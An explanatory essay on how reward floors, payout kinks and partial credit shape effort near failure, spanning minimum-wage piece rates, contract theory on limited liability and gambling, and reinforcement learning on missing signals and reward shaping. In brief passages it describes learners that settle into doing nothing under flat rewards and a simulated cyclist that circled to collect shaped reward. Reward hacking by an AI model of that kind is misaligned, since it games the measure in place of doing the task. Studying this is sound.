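# How reward floors and payout kinks change effort near failure

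## What floors and kinks are, and how an agent can respond to them

A reward schedule is a rule that turns an outcome into a reward. Sales commissions, exam grades, insurance payouts and the scores that engineers use to train AI systems are all reward schedules. An agent is the person, firm or program whose choices affect the outcome. Many schedules guarantee a minimum reward, or keep the reward constant once the outcome falls below some level. This protects people from bad luck, but it also changes what an agent gains by improving a result that is already going badly. The agent may stop trying, take a gamble, or collect the minimum and do something else.

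Many fruit farms, for example, pay a piece rate, a fixed sum per box, while the law guarantees a minimum hourly wage. *The Minimum Wage and Worker Productivity*, by the agricultural economist Hill, studies a Californian strawberry farm that paid whichever was higher. Until June 2013 the minimum there was $8.80 an hour. At $1.75 a box, the lowest piece rate the farm paid that year, a picker who filled four boxes an hour earned $7.00 and the farm added $1.80. A fifth box would have raised the piece earnings to $8.75 and cut the top-up to five cents, leaving the picker's pay at $8.80. In every year from 2010 to 2015, more than two thirds of the pickers received at least one top-up. Under a similar rule for American restaurants, described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Tips*, an employer may pay tipped staff $2.13 an hour but must make up the difference if tips do not bring them to the federal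 minimum wage.

### The shapes of a schedule

On a graph with the outcome on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis, the strawberry schedule is a horizontal line at $8.80 up to about five boxes an hour, then climbs. The $8.80 is the *reward floor*, the minimum the agent receives however bad the outcome is. The horizontal stretch is a *flat region*, a range of outcomes over which the reward does not change. The corner is a *payout kink*, a point where the slope, or the rate at which reward rises with the outcome, changes abruptly. In *Bunching*, a survey of research on such corners, Kleven (2016) distinguishes a kink from a notch, where the level of the reward jumps. A pass mark is a notch because the reward is flat below it, jumps, and is flat again above it.

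Floors and flat regions often occur together, but only the flat region removes the reward for improvement. A salesperson with a base salary plus 5% of all sales has a floor but no flat region, because pay rises from the first sale. A capped bonus has a flat region at the top, where better results no longer raise pay.

*Partial credit* is a reward between zero and full for an outcome that falls short of success. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares two rewards for models that learn to find paths through a network. One gives 1 if the entire path is valid and 0 otherwise, so its graph stays at zero and jumps at the end. The other rewards intermediate steps that pass certain checks, so its graph is a staircase, and a path can earn some reward without being valid as a whole. Near failure, partial credit rewards small improvements only if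 better wrong answers earn more than worse ones. Giving every wrong answer 0.3 just raises the floor.

An *opt-out payment* is a guaranteed reward for stopping or declining, available before the outcome is known. On the graph it is a horizontal line separate from the schedule's curve, and the agent must choose between the two. For example, an exam that gives one mark for a blank answer has an opt-out payment, and a student who tries and fails doesn't get that mark. If the exam instead gives at least one mark for any answer, however wrong, it has a floor, and the same student keeps the mark.

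### A worked example

Let s be the final outcome if the agent does nothing more, and let e be the effort the agent adds. The final outcome is then y = s + e. Effort costs the agent e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

If pay equals y, the agent maximises s + e − e²/2. Its slope in e is 1 − e, so the best choice is e = 1 for any s. That effort adds 1 to the outcome and costs 0.5, for a net value of 0.5.

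Now let pay be max(10, y), the larger of 10 and the outcome. An agent whose outcome stands below 10 can sensibly either do nothing and collect 10, or choose e = 1 and end with s + 1 − 0.5 = s + 0.5. Working is better only if s exceeds 9.5.

When s = 9.3, effort would lift the outcome to 10.3 but raise the agent's pay by only 0.3, less than the effort's cost of 0.5. The agent therefore stops, and the payer covers a shortfall of 0.7. If the agent had worked, it would have been worse off by 0.2 and the payer better off by 0.7, so stopping loses 0.5 of net value. This is *giving up* in the strict sense, which means withholding rescue effort (costly effort to improve an outcome already heading for failure) that would improve the outcome by more than it costs.

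A side payment of 0.4 for the work would leave both parties better off. The usual obstacle is that the payer cannot see effort. Economists call the resulting problem *moral hazard*, a change in hidden behaviour because someone else bears part of the loss. *Limited liability*, a rule or fact that caps how much an agent can lose, can also create a floor without a deliberate guarantee. If a company owes more than it is worth, its owner gains nothing from a small improvement because the creditors receive all of it. Some contracts that economists derive as optimal also have flat regions.

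The example also predicts that no agent's pay will fall between 10 and 10.5. An agent that starts just below 9.5 stays there and collects 10, while one that starts just above 9.5 finishes just above 10.5. A later version of Hill's study, which the Offsetting Behaviour blog post *Minimum wages and piece rate work* (2019) quotes at length, also predicts a gap in earnings just above the minimum wage.

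In a preliminary version of the study, Hill estimated that the slowest pickers took almost a minute longer per box, relative to the fastest, after the minimum rose to $9.05. The plotted daily averages show no clear shift at that date, so the finding depends on the statistical adjustments. The later version has stronger evidence from two harvest seasons, in which increases of about 3% in the minimum cut the average picker's productivity by 7%. It also finds no effect from placebo increases in a season when the minimum did not change.

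Other workers have responded the opposite way. Ku (2022), in *Does Minimum Wage Increase Labor Productivity?*, found signs of greater effort among piece-rate workers after Florida raised its minimum wage in 2009. Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2021), in *Minimum Wage and Individual Worker Productivity*, offer an explanation based on sales staff at a large American retailer. A higher floor makes pay depend less on output, which reduces effort, but it also makes the job more valuable, so workers have more to lose if a supervisor catches them slacking. Across 70 increases in the minimum wage, sales per hour rose on average but fell in stores with few supervisors per worker. Hill's farm did not dismiss pickers for repeatedly falling below the minimum, so only the first effect would have remained. The max(10, y) example also leaves out dismissal, and its prediction applies only where workers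 keep the minimum even if they slack.

### Adding luck

Real agents rarely know exactly what the outcome will be. Suppose that luck, zero on average, shifts the outcome up or down after the agent has chosen its effort. One more unit of effort raises pay by 1 if the outcome ends above the floor of 10 and by nothing if it ends below. The expected reward for that unit is therefore the chance of ending above the floor. The agent works until the cost of a further unit, which equals e, matches that chance. The last column of the table assumes that luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

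| Starting level s | Effort without a floor | Effort with the floor, no luck | Effort with the floor and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 9.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 9.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Effort now falls gradually instead of dropping from 1 to 0, although part of the sudden drop remains if the standard deviation is below about 0.4. Agents that start above the floor also work a little less, because bad luck might make their work worthless to them. The gap in pay fills in as well, so agents may be giving up even when earnings data look smooth.

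Greater variation in luck can lower or raise effort. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 lowers effort at s = 11 from 0.98 to 0.82, but raises it at s = 8 from 0.02 to 0.18, because an agent far below the floor needs good luck before its effort can raise its reward. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, proved more generally that under contracts that pay only above a threshold, reducing noise raises effort when the threshold is low and lowers it when the threshold is high.

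Luck also makes effort under a floor differ from effort under an opt-out payment. Suppose the agent can take 10 for stopping, and receives plain y if it continues. Without luck, it behaves as it does under the floor, stopping when s is below 9.5 and working when s is above. When luck affects the outcome, an agent that continues bears its own losses, so it gets the full return on each unit of effort and chooses e = 1. With this kind of opt-out payment, the agent therefore makes either a full effort or none, whereas under a floor it often makes a partial effort. At s = 9.7, for example, effort is 0.63 under the floor and 1 under the opt-out payment.

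### Agents that learn the schedule by trial and error

The agent in the example knows the formula for its pay. Many AI systems have no such formula to work from and learn by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is a thermostat and should keep a room at 70°F. Its *policy* is the rule that sets how likely it is to turn the heater on or off at each temperature. The *reward* is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the total reward over an attempt, often with later rewards counting for less. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many attempts it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because doing so has brought more reward.

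*Policy gradient* methods are a common way to make that adjustment. The program makes several attempts and compares each return with an average. It then changes its internal numbers so that actions in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. When the program is a language model, the action is usually a complete answer with a single reward. Group-relative training, a popular variant, takes the average over several answers to the same prompt.

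If every attempt earns the same reward, no attempt is better than average, so the rewards give no direction for changing the policy. This is a *missing signal*. For example, a thermostat that switches at random in a freezing room and never gets the temperature near 68°F would earn 0 every time and learn nothing about heating. The same problem occurs when rewards are equal but high, and nearly equal rewards cause nearly as much trouble. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the expected update for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the rewards' standard deviation. The constant depends on the network and the length of its answers. If the constant stays the same, a standard deviation 1,000 times smaller makes this upper limit 100 times smaller, even if the model's answers are far from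 the best available.

A person who can read the schedule and a program that can only sample it may therefore act differently under the same rule. Suppose the reward is again max(10, y), without luck, and s = 9.7. A person can work out that full effort yields 10.2 after costs and stopping yields 10, so they work. A learner whose early attempts all use efforts between 0 and 0.3 receives 10 each time, less the cost of its effort. Within that range, more effort lowers its net reward, so it learns to do nothing. It would have to try efforts above about 0.37 to do better than stopping. It ends up idle like the agent at s = 9.3, although unlike that agent it could have gained by working. If training doesn't subtract the cost of effort, those early attempts all earn exactly 10 and the policy doesn't change.

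But people sometimes misread schedules. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, examined American tax records around a kink in Social Security, the public pension. In 2019, claimants under 66 lost one dollar of current benefits for every two they earned above $17,640. Earnings clustered near the limit, almost entirely just below it, and employment dropped by about 0.3 percentage points right at the limit, which a correctly understood kink would not cause. The researchers infer that at least 4.5% of their sample mistook the kink for a sudden loss of benefits.

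### Telling four responses apart

Low average performance near failure has at least four possible explanations. One is that the agent is giving up, meaning that it could do better and would if improvement raised its reward. We can test this by rewarding improvement within the flat region, or raising the reward for results above it, and seeing whether effort returns without new training. Hill's pickers sped up when the farm raised the piece rate, and the later version of the study estimates that an increase of 4 to 6% would have offset the slowdown.

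*Gambling* means adding risk to an outcome without raising its average, and it shows up as a wider spread of results. Suppose the idle agent at s = 9.3 can flip a coin that adds or subtracts 2. Its outcome is then 11.3 or 7.3, which still averages 9.3, but its pay is 11.3 or 10, which averages 10.65. The floor makes the reward a *convex payoff*, one whose slope rises with the outcome, so the agent keeps the gains and someone else absorbs the losses. Under the opt-out payment, an agent that cares only about averages gains nothing from the same coin flip. Gambling can also make some effort worthwhile again. With an even chance of ending above the floor, the agent's best effort rises from 0 to 0.5, so more work near failure does not by itself show that an agent is playing safe.

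How an agent can collect the minimum with little effort depends on what it must do to qualify. In Hill's model, crew managers require some minimum output, and a picker on the guaranteed wage may slow down until they just meet it. Results then cluster at the lowest level that qualifies, and move when the condition changes. They also depend on what else the agent could be doing, whereas plain giving up involves no second activity. If the time saved by stopping is worth 0.2 elsewhere, the agent in the example stops whenever s is below 9.7, instead of below 9.5.

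A learner with a missing signal may not know how to rescue the task. Doubling the reward for success does nothing if none of its attempts succeed, but showing it a few good attempts can help a lot. Razin and colleagues found this with two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. On some datasets, training a model to imitate correct answers for 1% of the inputs before reinforcement learning let it reach 96% of the reward it reached when the imitation stage covered all the inputs. Such examples would do little for an agent that already knows how to rescue the task but stops because the reward doesn't justify the effort.

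## Contract theory: effort and gambling under convex pay

Contract theory is the part of economics that derives pay schedules from the aims of the people who sign them. In its models, flat pay near failure is often the cheapest way to motivate effort, provided that the agent chooses the effort before knowing how the task is going and cannot change how risky it is. Without those conditions, the best schedule can be very different.

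### Hidden effort and limited liability

In the standard model, the agent works for a principal, who owns the output and offers a schedule that pays w(y) for output y. The agent accepts if the offer is at least as good as their best alternative, whose value economists call the *reservation utility*, and then chooses an effort at some personal cost. Output depends on both effort and luck. The principal sees the output but not the effort, so the schedule has to make the desired effort the agent's best choice.

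If the agent is rich and *risk-neutral* (cares only about average pay), the solution is to sell them the business for a fixed price. The agent then keeps all the output and so gets the full return on every unit of effort. Limited liability rules this out, because an agent who cannot pay after a bad year cannot credibly promise the price. In what follows, pay cannot fall below zero unless stated otherwise.

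A small example shows what limited liability does to the best schedule. Hard work costs the agent 6 and changes the odds of three possible outputs:

| | Output 0 | Output 50 | Output 100 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slacking | 50% | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Hard work | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60 |

A 20% share of output pays the agent 12 on average for working and 6 for slacking, and the difference just covers the cost of the work. A bonus of 20, paid only when output is 100, creates the same difference but costs the principal less, since it pays the agent 8 on average for working and 2 for slacking. Money paid at an output of 50 doesn't encourage effort, because that output is equally likely whether the agent works or slacks. Money paid at an output of 0 discourages effort, because a slacker collects it more often.

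Innes (1990), in *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices*, worked out this logic for an entrepreneur who raises money from investors and can repay them only from the project's output. Georgiadis, in *Module 7*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. The entrepreneur chooses a repayment r(q) for each output q, anywhere between 0 and q. Investors must recover their outlay on average, and the planned effort must be the one the entrepreneur would choose. Let λ be the value of relaxing the investors' condition and μ the value of relaxing the effort condition. Let l(q) be the *likelihood ratio*, the proportional rise in the probability of q when effort rises slightly. Raising r(q) by one unit then changes the objective, per unit of probability, by

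λ − 1 − μ·l(q).

The repayment r does not appear in this expression, so the best repayment is always at one of its limits, where either the investors take everything or the entrepreneur keeps everything. If higher output is always stronger evidence of effort (the *monotone likelihood ratio property*), the entrepreneur gets nothing below a single output threshold and the whole output above it.

Such a jump would be easy to abuse. An entrepreneur just short of the threshold could secretly borrow enough to cross it and repay the loan afterwards, while investors would gain by sabotaging a project that was about to succeed. Innes therefore added the condition that repayments never fall as output rises. The best contract is then ordinary debt. Investors receive all output up to a face value D, and the entrepreneur keeps max(0, q − D), which is zero up to D and rises one for one with output above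 it. Any other contract that meets the condition and repays investors equally well would give the entrepreneur more after bad results and less after good ones, so the entrepreneur would put in less effort.

Debt can also make lenders refuse a worthwhile project. Suppose, following the credit model in Georgiadis's notes, that a project needs 100 and returns 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Working costs the entrepreneur 50 and raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, for a net value of 10. An entrepreneur who puts in 20 and borrows 80 must promise to repay 100, because lenders are repaid only 80% of the time. The entrepreneur keeps 100 after a success, so working raises their expected payoff by 50, exactly what it costs. An entrepreneur who puts in only 10 must promise 112.5, and working would raise their expected payoff by just 43.75. Lenders foresee that this entrepreneur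 would not work, so they refuse the loan.

The flat region can also be at the top. Poblete and Spulber (2011) compare the return on incentives in good and bad luck. The best contract for a risk-neutral agent is debt if the return rises with luck, and a capped bonus if it falls. Under a capped bonus, pay rises with improvement after bad luck but stops rising after good luck.

A minimum payment produces similarly shaped contracts when the agent is risk-averse. Kadan and Swinkels (2006), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, look for the cheapest contract that gets the agent to exert a given level of effort. If the minimum rules out the contract that the principal would otherwise use, the replacement pays exactly the minimum over a range of low outcomes. Their example is a retail chain that pays the minimum wage plus a commission on sales above a threshold. If the chain pays just enough to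 keep its staff, a higher minimum wage raises both the threshold and the commission rate above it. If staff already receive more than it takes to keep them, the new contract pays them more at every level of sales.

Kadan and Swinkels also found that a pay floor can matter even if nobody's pay falls to it. Without a floor, the best contract might make a salesperson pay the firm $10,000 after a poor period. Once the law forbids negative pay, the firm may want a different level of effort, and the best contract may never pay less than $20,000. Finding nobody at the floor in pay records is therefore weak evidence that the floor has no effect.

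### When the agent prefers to do almost nothing

Economists usually use a shortcut, the *first-order approach*, to search for the best contract. They check that the agent cannot gain from slightly more or less effort, and assume that the agent cannot gain from larger changes either. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) shows when that assumption fails.

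In the paper's main example, the owner of a small company hires a manager with $50,000 of independent wealth. The manager is risk-averse, with utility equal to the logarithm of wealth. Effort is measured by the average output it produces, in dollars, and actual output is normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of $20,000. If the manager's best alternative is worth nothing, the optimal contract pays zero for any output below $113,100. The manager's expected utility then has two equally high peaks, one at almost no effort and one at the recommended effort of $177,200.

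The shortcut compares the higher effort only with nearby effort levels. Under the contract it produces, the manager is better off at the higher effort than at those nearby levels, but better off still doing almost nothing, so a manager who accepted the contract would barely work. To prevent this, the owner has to change the terms until the manager is equally well off with the higher effort and with almost none.

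At the recommended effort, the manager has less than a one in a thousand chance of ending up in the flat region, because the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations below the average result. The flat region matters because it discourages small efforts. From zero effort, the threshold is more than five standard deviations away, so an extra $10,000 of effort has a cost but almost no chance of bringing in pay. An agent starting at 9.7 under the max(10, y) schedule faced the same two peaks.

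In this example, the problem disappears and the first-order approach works if the manager's alternative is worth more than about $600 for certain. A more generous contract starts paying at a lower output, and the upper peak rises faster than the lower one. Azevedo and Wolff prove that this happens under fairly general conditions, but their result depends on the monotone likelihood ratio property. If extreme luck is common, a terrible result is poor evidence of low effort, so the contract penalises it only lightly. Low effort can then remain attractive even when the agent has good alternatives.

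### Agents who learn the result halfway

The entrepreneur in Innes's model and the manager in Azevedo and Wolff's choose their effort once, before chance affects the outcome, so neither ever sees a task partly fail and decides whether to rescue it. Adding that decision to the model gives the principal a reason to let the agent give up in some cases.

A principal hires an agent for a task with two halves. Each half succeeds with probability 0.6 if the agent works and 0.3 if not. Working costs the agent 6 per half, and each success is worth 50 to the principal. A payment of 20 per success makes work just worthwhile in both halves, because working raises the expected payment for each half by 0.3 × 20 = 6. The principal pays the agent 24 on average and keeps 36.

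If the principal instead pays 43.3 for two successes and nothing otherwise, the agent still works in the first half, and works in the second if the first succeeded. After an early failure, which happens 40% of the time, the agent can no longer earn anything and stops working, although more work would add 15 to expected output at a cost of 6. Stopping reduces the total value of the task by 3.6 on average. But average pay falls to 15.6, so the principal keeps 38.4, more than before. Paying for each success becomes more profitable only if a success is worth more than 70.

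Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, concluded instead that the best contract is linear. Their agent works continuously and can adjust effort at any time in response to the results so far. The agent's risk aversion does not change with wealth, so past results affect neither the cost of effort today nor the agent's attitude to risk. The principal therefore wants the same effort every day, and a linear contract provides it by giving the same reward for improvement whatever has happened so far. With a year-end threshold, an agent who was far behind or safely ahead would ease off.

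This argument for linear pay only works if the agent can bear losses, because the pay line has no floor. A second argument applies to agents who cannot lose money but can gamble. It uses an approach in which the agent chooses the whole distribution of outcomes as well as its average. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) traces this approach to the same 1987 paper.

### Free gambling and linear pay

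Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, study an agent who first works and then gambles. Events happen in this order:

1. The principal offers a schedule, and the agent accepts or refuses it.
2. The agent chooses an effort and bears its cost.
3. An intermediate output x appears, which only the agent sees.
4. The agent can replace x with any gamble that has an average of x, at no cost.
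5. The final output y appears, and the principal pays according to y.

Economists call the gamble in step 4 *mean-preserving noise*. For example, an executive who sees that the company will miss its quarterly earnings target may cut maintenance, which makes earnings look better but risks a serious breakdown later. A fund manager can make a portfolio riskier partway through the year.

Let v(y) be the agent's utility from the pay at output y, which for a risk-neutral agent is simply the pay. The best the agent can do from x is the *concave closure* of v:

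vᶜ(x) = the largest possible value of (1 − p)·v(w) + p·v(z), where (1 − p)·w + p·z = x.

Here w and z are the two results of the gamble and p is the probability of z. On a graph, the concave closure is like a string pulled tight over the top of the schedule, passing straight over any dip.

An entrepreneur whose project carries a debt of 50 receives max(0, y − 50), where output y ranges from 0 to 100. Pay is 0 at an output of 0 and 50 at an output of 100, and it dips below the straight line between those points, so the best gamble always has those two outputs as its results.

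| Output before gambling | Pay without gambling | Chance of 100 in the gamble | Expected pay with gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20% | 10 |
| 40 | 0 | 40% | 20 |
| 60 | 10 | 60% | 30 |
| 90 | 40 | 90% | 45 |

Expected pay is now half of output at every level, including below the kink. An agent who raises the intermediate output from 40 to 41 raises the chance of a final output of 100 by one percentage point, which adds 0.5 to expected pay. Without gambling, the same improvement would earn nothing.

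If effort e again costs e²/2 and adds e to output, an agent certain to finish below 50 makes no effort without gambling and an effort of 0.5 with it. The net value of that effort is 0.375, out of a possible 0.5. With gambling, an agent certain to finish above 50 cuts effort from 1 to 0.5, because half of each improvement now goes to the principal. Free gambling therefore leads to moderate effort at every level instead of giving up, but the bet that follows ruins many outcomes. For example, an output of 40 becomes 0 six times out of ten, and the principal, who would have kept all 40, keeps 20 on average. The effort also has to come before the bet, because small improvements again earn nothing once output has fallen to 0.

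Barron and colleagues next show that the principal gains nothing by allowing the gambling. The principal can instead offer the concave closure, which here means paying half of output. The agent's expected pay from each intermediate output stays the same, so effort stays the same, but the agent no longer gains from gambling. The principal does at least as well as before, and strictly better if either side is risk-averse. The search for the best contract can therefore exclude every schedule under which the slope of the agent's utility rises with output. Barron and colleagues call this restriction the *no-gaming constraint*.

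For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, the constraint makes linear pay optimal. The principal would still like to shift pay towards high outputs, for Innes's reasons, and a straight line does this as much as possible without its slope rising. Any schedule that bends downwards can be replaced with a line that starts at the same pay for the worst output and leaves the agent equally well off overall. With the line, the principal pays less when output is low and more only when it is high, so the agent works at least as hard. The slope of the best line equals the agent's marginal cost of effort at the desired level, and never exceeds 1.

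The three-output example shows how gambling eliminates the saving from convex pay. Under the bonus of 20 for an output of 100, an agent who reaches 50 can take an even bet between 0 and 100, which gives expected pay of 10. The agent still finds hard work just worthwhile, but its average cost to the principal rises from 8 to 12, the same as under the 20% share. If both sides are risk-neutral, the principal is indifferent between the bonus and the share. If the principal is even slightly risk-averse, linear pay is the only optimal choice. Linear pay is also optimal if the principal likes risk, as a bank's shareholders might when they expect a bailout.

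Linear pay can be expensive where disasters are possible. Pay cannot be negative, so the line has to start from zero at the worst output the agent could gamble on. With a slope of one half and a worst output of 0, the agent earns 20 at an output of 40. If the worst output is −100, the agent earns 70 at the same output. Barron and colleagues show that as the worst output falls without limit, the optimal effort for the principal to induce shrinks towards zero.

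When the agent is risk-averse, the constraint applies to the agent's utility, so pay in dollars can still curve upwards because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. If the agent's alternatives do not constrain the contract, utility rises in a straight line over all outputs that are evidence of less than the desired effort. When the agent cannot gamble, utility can instead be flat over much of that range, as in Azevedo and Wolff's example.

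### Tolerating an early failure

A linear contract pays the same for a failure followed by a success as for a success followed by a failure. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) argues that a principal who wants new ideas should pay more when the failure comes first.

His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent can shirk, use a known method or try a new one. The new method is at first less likely to succeed than the known one, but if it succeeds, it is probably better. An agent who *explores* tries the new method first, keeps it after a success and returns to the known method after a failure.

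Suppose that the two-half task also has a new method, which either always succeeds or succeeds one time in ten, with even odds. It costs the agent 6 per half, like the known method. Its chance of success is 0.55 on the first try and about 0.92 after one success. Exploring yields 1.325 successes on average, against 1.2 from the known method. By Manso's formulas, the cheapest contract that makes the agent explore pays as follows:

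| First half | Second half | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 27.7 |
| Failure | Success | 20 |
| Success | Failure | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 |

This costs the principal 19.4 on average. Paying 20 for every success would also lead the agent to explore here, but would cost 26.5. The cheaper contract pays nothing for an early success alone, because the known method is more likely to produce one. After an early failure, the agent can still earn 20 by succeeding later. Under the bonus for two successes, the agent gave up after an early failure because there was nothing left to earn. The cheaper contract therefore tolerates early failure by giving the agent a new chance to earn. It has no reward floor, since two failures still pay zero.

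The best contract pays for early failure itself when the new method is burdensome enough that the agent would otherwise use the known one, and when an early failure is better evidence of exploring than two successes are. Manso calls this kind of exploration radical. Shirkers also fail often, so the principal has to combine the payment with a larger reward for two successes.

Unlike ordinary pay for performance, these contracts also require the principal to commit to the second-period reward in advance and the agent to learn whether the first attempt worked. With only short-term contracts, a reward for early success steers the agent towards the known method, while a reward for early failure encourages shirking. Threatening to fire agents who fail discourages shirking, but it can also push them towards the known method.

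Manso describes how Bank of America turned 25 branches into test sites for new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team would lose acceptance within the bank if too many experiments failed, and executives considered raising the target to 40%. The team apparently doubted that the bank would tolerate failure, which is the commitment problem in the model.

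Manso's later laboratory work with Ederer supported the basic prediction. However, the theory depends on each period having only two possible results. If a new method can produce an unusually large early success, the principal may reward that success instead of paying for failure. Manso thinks payments for failure would still be common, because such successes are rare.

### Encouraging initiative

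In Barron and colleagues' model, the agent takes more risk than the principal wants, but in many jobs people are tempted to take less. A researcher can choose a safe topic that will very probably lead to a publication, and a salesperson can visit reliable small customers instead of trying for a large one. *Initiative* (Chade and Swinkels, 2025) models a risk-averse agent who secretly chooses between a safe project, which needs no effort and usually gives a middling result, and a risky project, whose results depend on effort.

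The three-output example can include such a choice if we add a safe project that produces 50 with probability 80%, and 0 or 100 with probability 10% each. Its average output is 50, against 60 for hard work on the risky project. An output of 0 is now mixed evidence, because it is two and a half times as likely after slacking as after hard work, but twice as likely after hard work on the risky project as after the safe one. An output of 50 suggests that the agent chose the safe project, and an output of 100 is good evidence of both effort and initiative.

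The best contract often follows this evidence, paying more for very poor and very good results, and less for those in between, than a contract that only has to motivate effort. In an important class of cases, this makes pay more convex. Chade and Swinkels conclude that going easy on failure is only half of the remedy, and that pay for mediocre results must also be lower. If the safe project is attractive enough, pay may even fall as output rises from poor to middling.

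The pattern has exceptions, because a change that encourages initiative also affects effort. If the change weakens effort, the principal may have to treat the very worst results more harshly than before, and if it strengthens effort, the very best results may earn less. The need for initiative also tends to push the desired effort away from the middle. The principal asks for more effort when output is very valuable, and otherwise asks for less or settles for the safe project.

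### The assumptions that separate these results

Without gambling, the bonus of 20 for an output of 100 is just enough to encourage initiative, because a risk-neutral agent nets 2 from either hard work on the risky project or the safe project. The bonus costs 8 on average, while a linear contract would need to give the agent a 60% share, at a cost of 36. But if the agent can gamble freely after seeing the project's result, the safe project followed by a bet is worth 10 and hard work only 6, so the agent chooses the safe project and gambles with its output.

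Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, gives another example in which convex incentives earn the principal more than linear ones as long as the agent cannot gamble. Output is effort plus a random amount that is never negative and averages 1. Effort e costs the agent e²/2, and the agent could get 1 elsewhere. A bonus of 1.5 for reaching an output of 1 leads the agent to choose an effort of 1, which guarantees the bonus, and the principal earns 0.5. The best linear contract gives the agent 73% of output and earns the principal 0.46. If the agent could gamble freely between outputs of 0 and 1, effort under the bonus would fall to about 0.55 and the principal's profit to 0.18, while the linear contract would still earn 0.46.

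Real gambles usually cost the agent something, for example because the agent has to hide them. Barron and colleagues extend their model to include a cost that rises with the spread of the gamble. If the cost is k times the variance, the best pay for a risk-neutral agent is a straight line plus k·y², where y is output. Pay can therefore be more convex without encouraging gambling when gambling is more costly.

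A sharp kink remains a problem even then. If pay is max(0, y − 50) and the agent's output y is exactly 50, an even bet on gaining or losing δ raises expected pay by δ/2 and costs k·δ², so a small enough bet is always worth taking. A smooth curve avoids this because the gain from a small bet shrinks as fast as its cost.

The optimal contract depends on which gambles the manager can take, as well as on how much those gambles lower the average return. In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, Palomino and Prat (2002) assume that a fund has an efficient level of risk, and that moving above or below it lowers the average return. The manager can choose only the level of risk, and cannot construct any bet they like. If the first-order approach is also valid, a simple bonus for beating a threshold is optimal, although such a bonus would fail if the manager could gamble freely. Barron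 and colleagues found that linear pay can remain optimal when an agent chooses among all possible bets in advance, so the difference is not explained by Palomino and Prat's manager choosing the risk before seeing any result.

In Palomino and Prat's model, the bonus generally does not lead to the efficient level of risk. When effort has only a small effect, whether the manager takes too much or too little risk depends on how quickly returns fall as he moves away from the efficient level. If they fall steeply, the principal sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. If they fall slowly, the principal sets a low threshold and the manager is too cautious. This implies that managers with access to sophisticated financial instruments, who can adjust risk with little loss of return, will often be too cautious, while those who choose among real projects, where changing the risk reduces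 returns more, will take too much risk.

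## Reinforcement learning theory: which reward changes alter behaviour

Engineers who train AI systems often change a task's reward, for example to speed up learning or to limit the effect of disasters. Such changes can also alter which behaviour is best. Reinforcement learning theory shows that one class of additions to the reward never does this, but reward floors fall outside that class.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

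The theory describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R and moves to a new state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight unless γ = 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average return from any state.

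*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise wander for a long time before reaching its goal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how it can go wrong. A cyclist moves along a line of positions. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose an engineer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back now gives a total reward of 1, so the cyclist can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

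Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the additions that avoid this. The engineer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, which assigns a number to every state. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new task and the original task have the same optimal policies. If the cyclist's potential rises by 3 with each position, a move forward earns an extra 3, a move back loses 3, and a ride that returns to its starting position gains nothing extra overall.

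The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, in which E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ·max Q(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

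This is the Bellman equation of the new task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The value of every action in state s has therefore fallen by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. As Klassen notes, the same shift applies to the value of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

Without discounting, the theorem requires the potential to be zero once the task has ended. Any credit the agent has built up along the way is then subtracted at the end. If the agent instead keeps partial credit after falling short, the best policy can change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition that is not potential-based leads to the wrong policy in some task. Potential-based additions are therefore the only safe choice for an engineer who knows nothing else about the task.

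### Why a floor under the total is different

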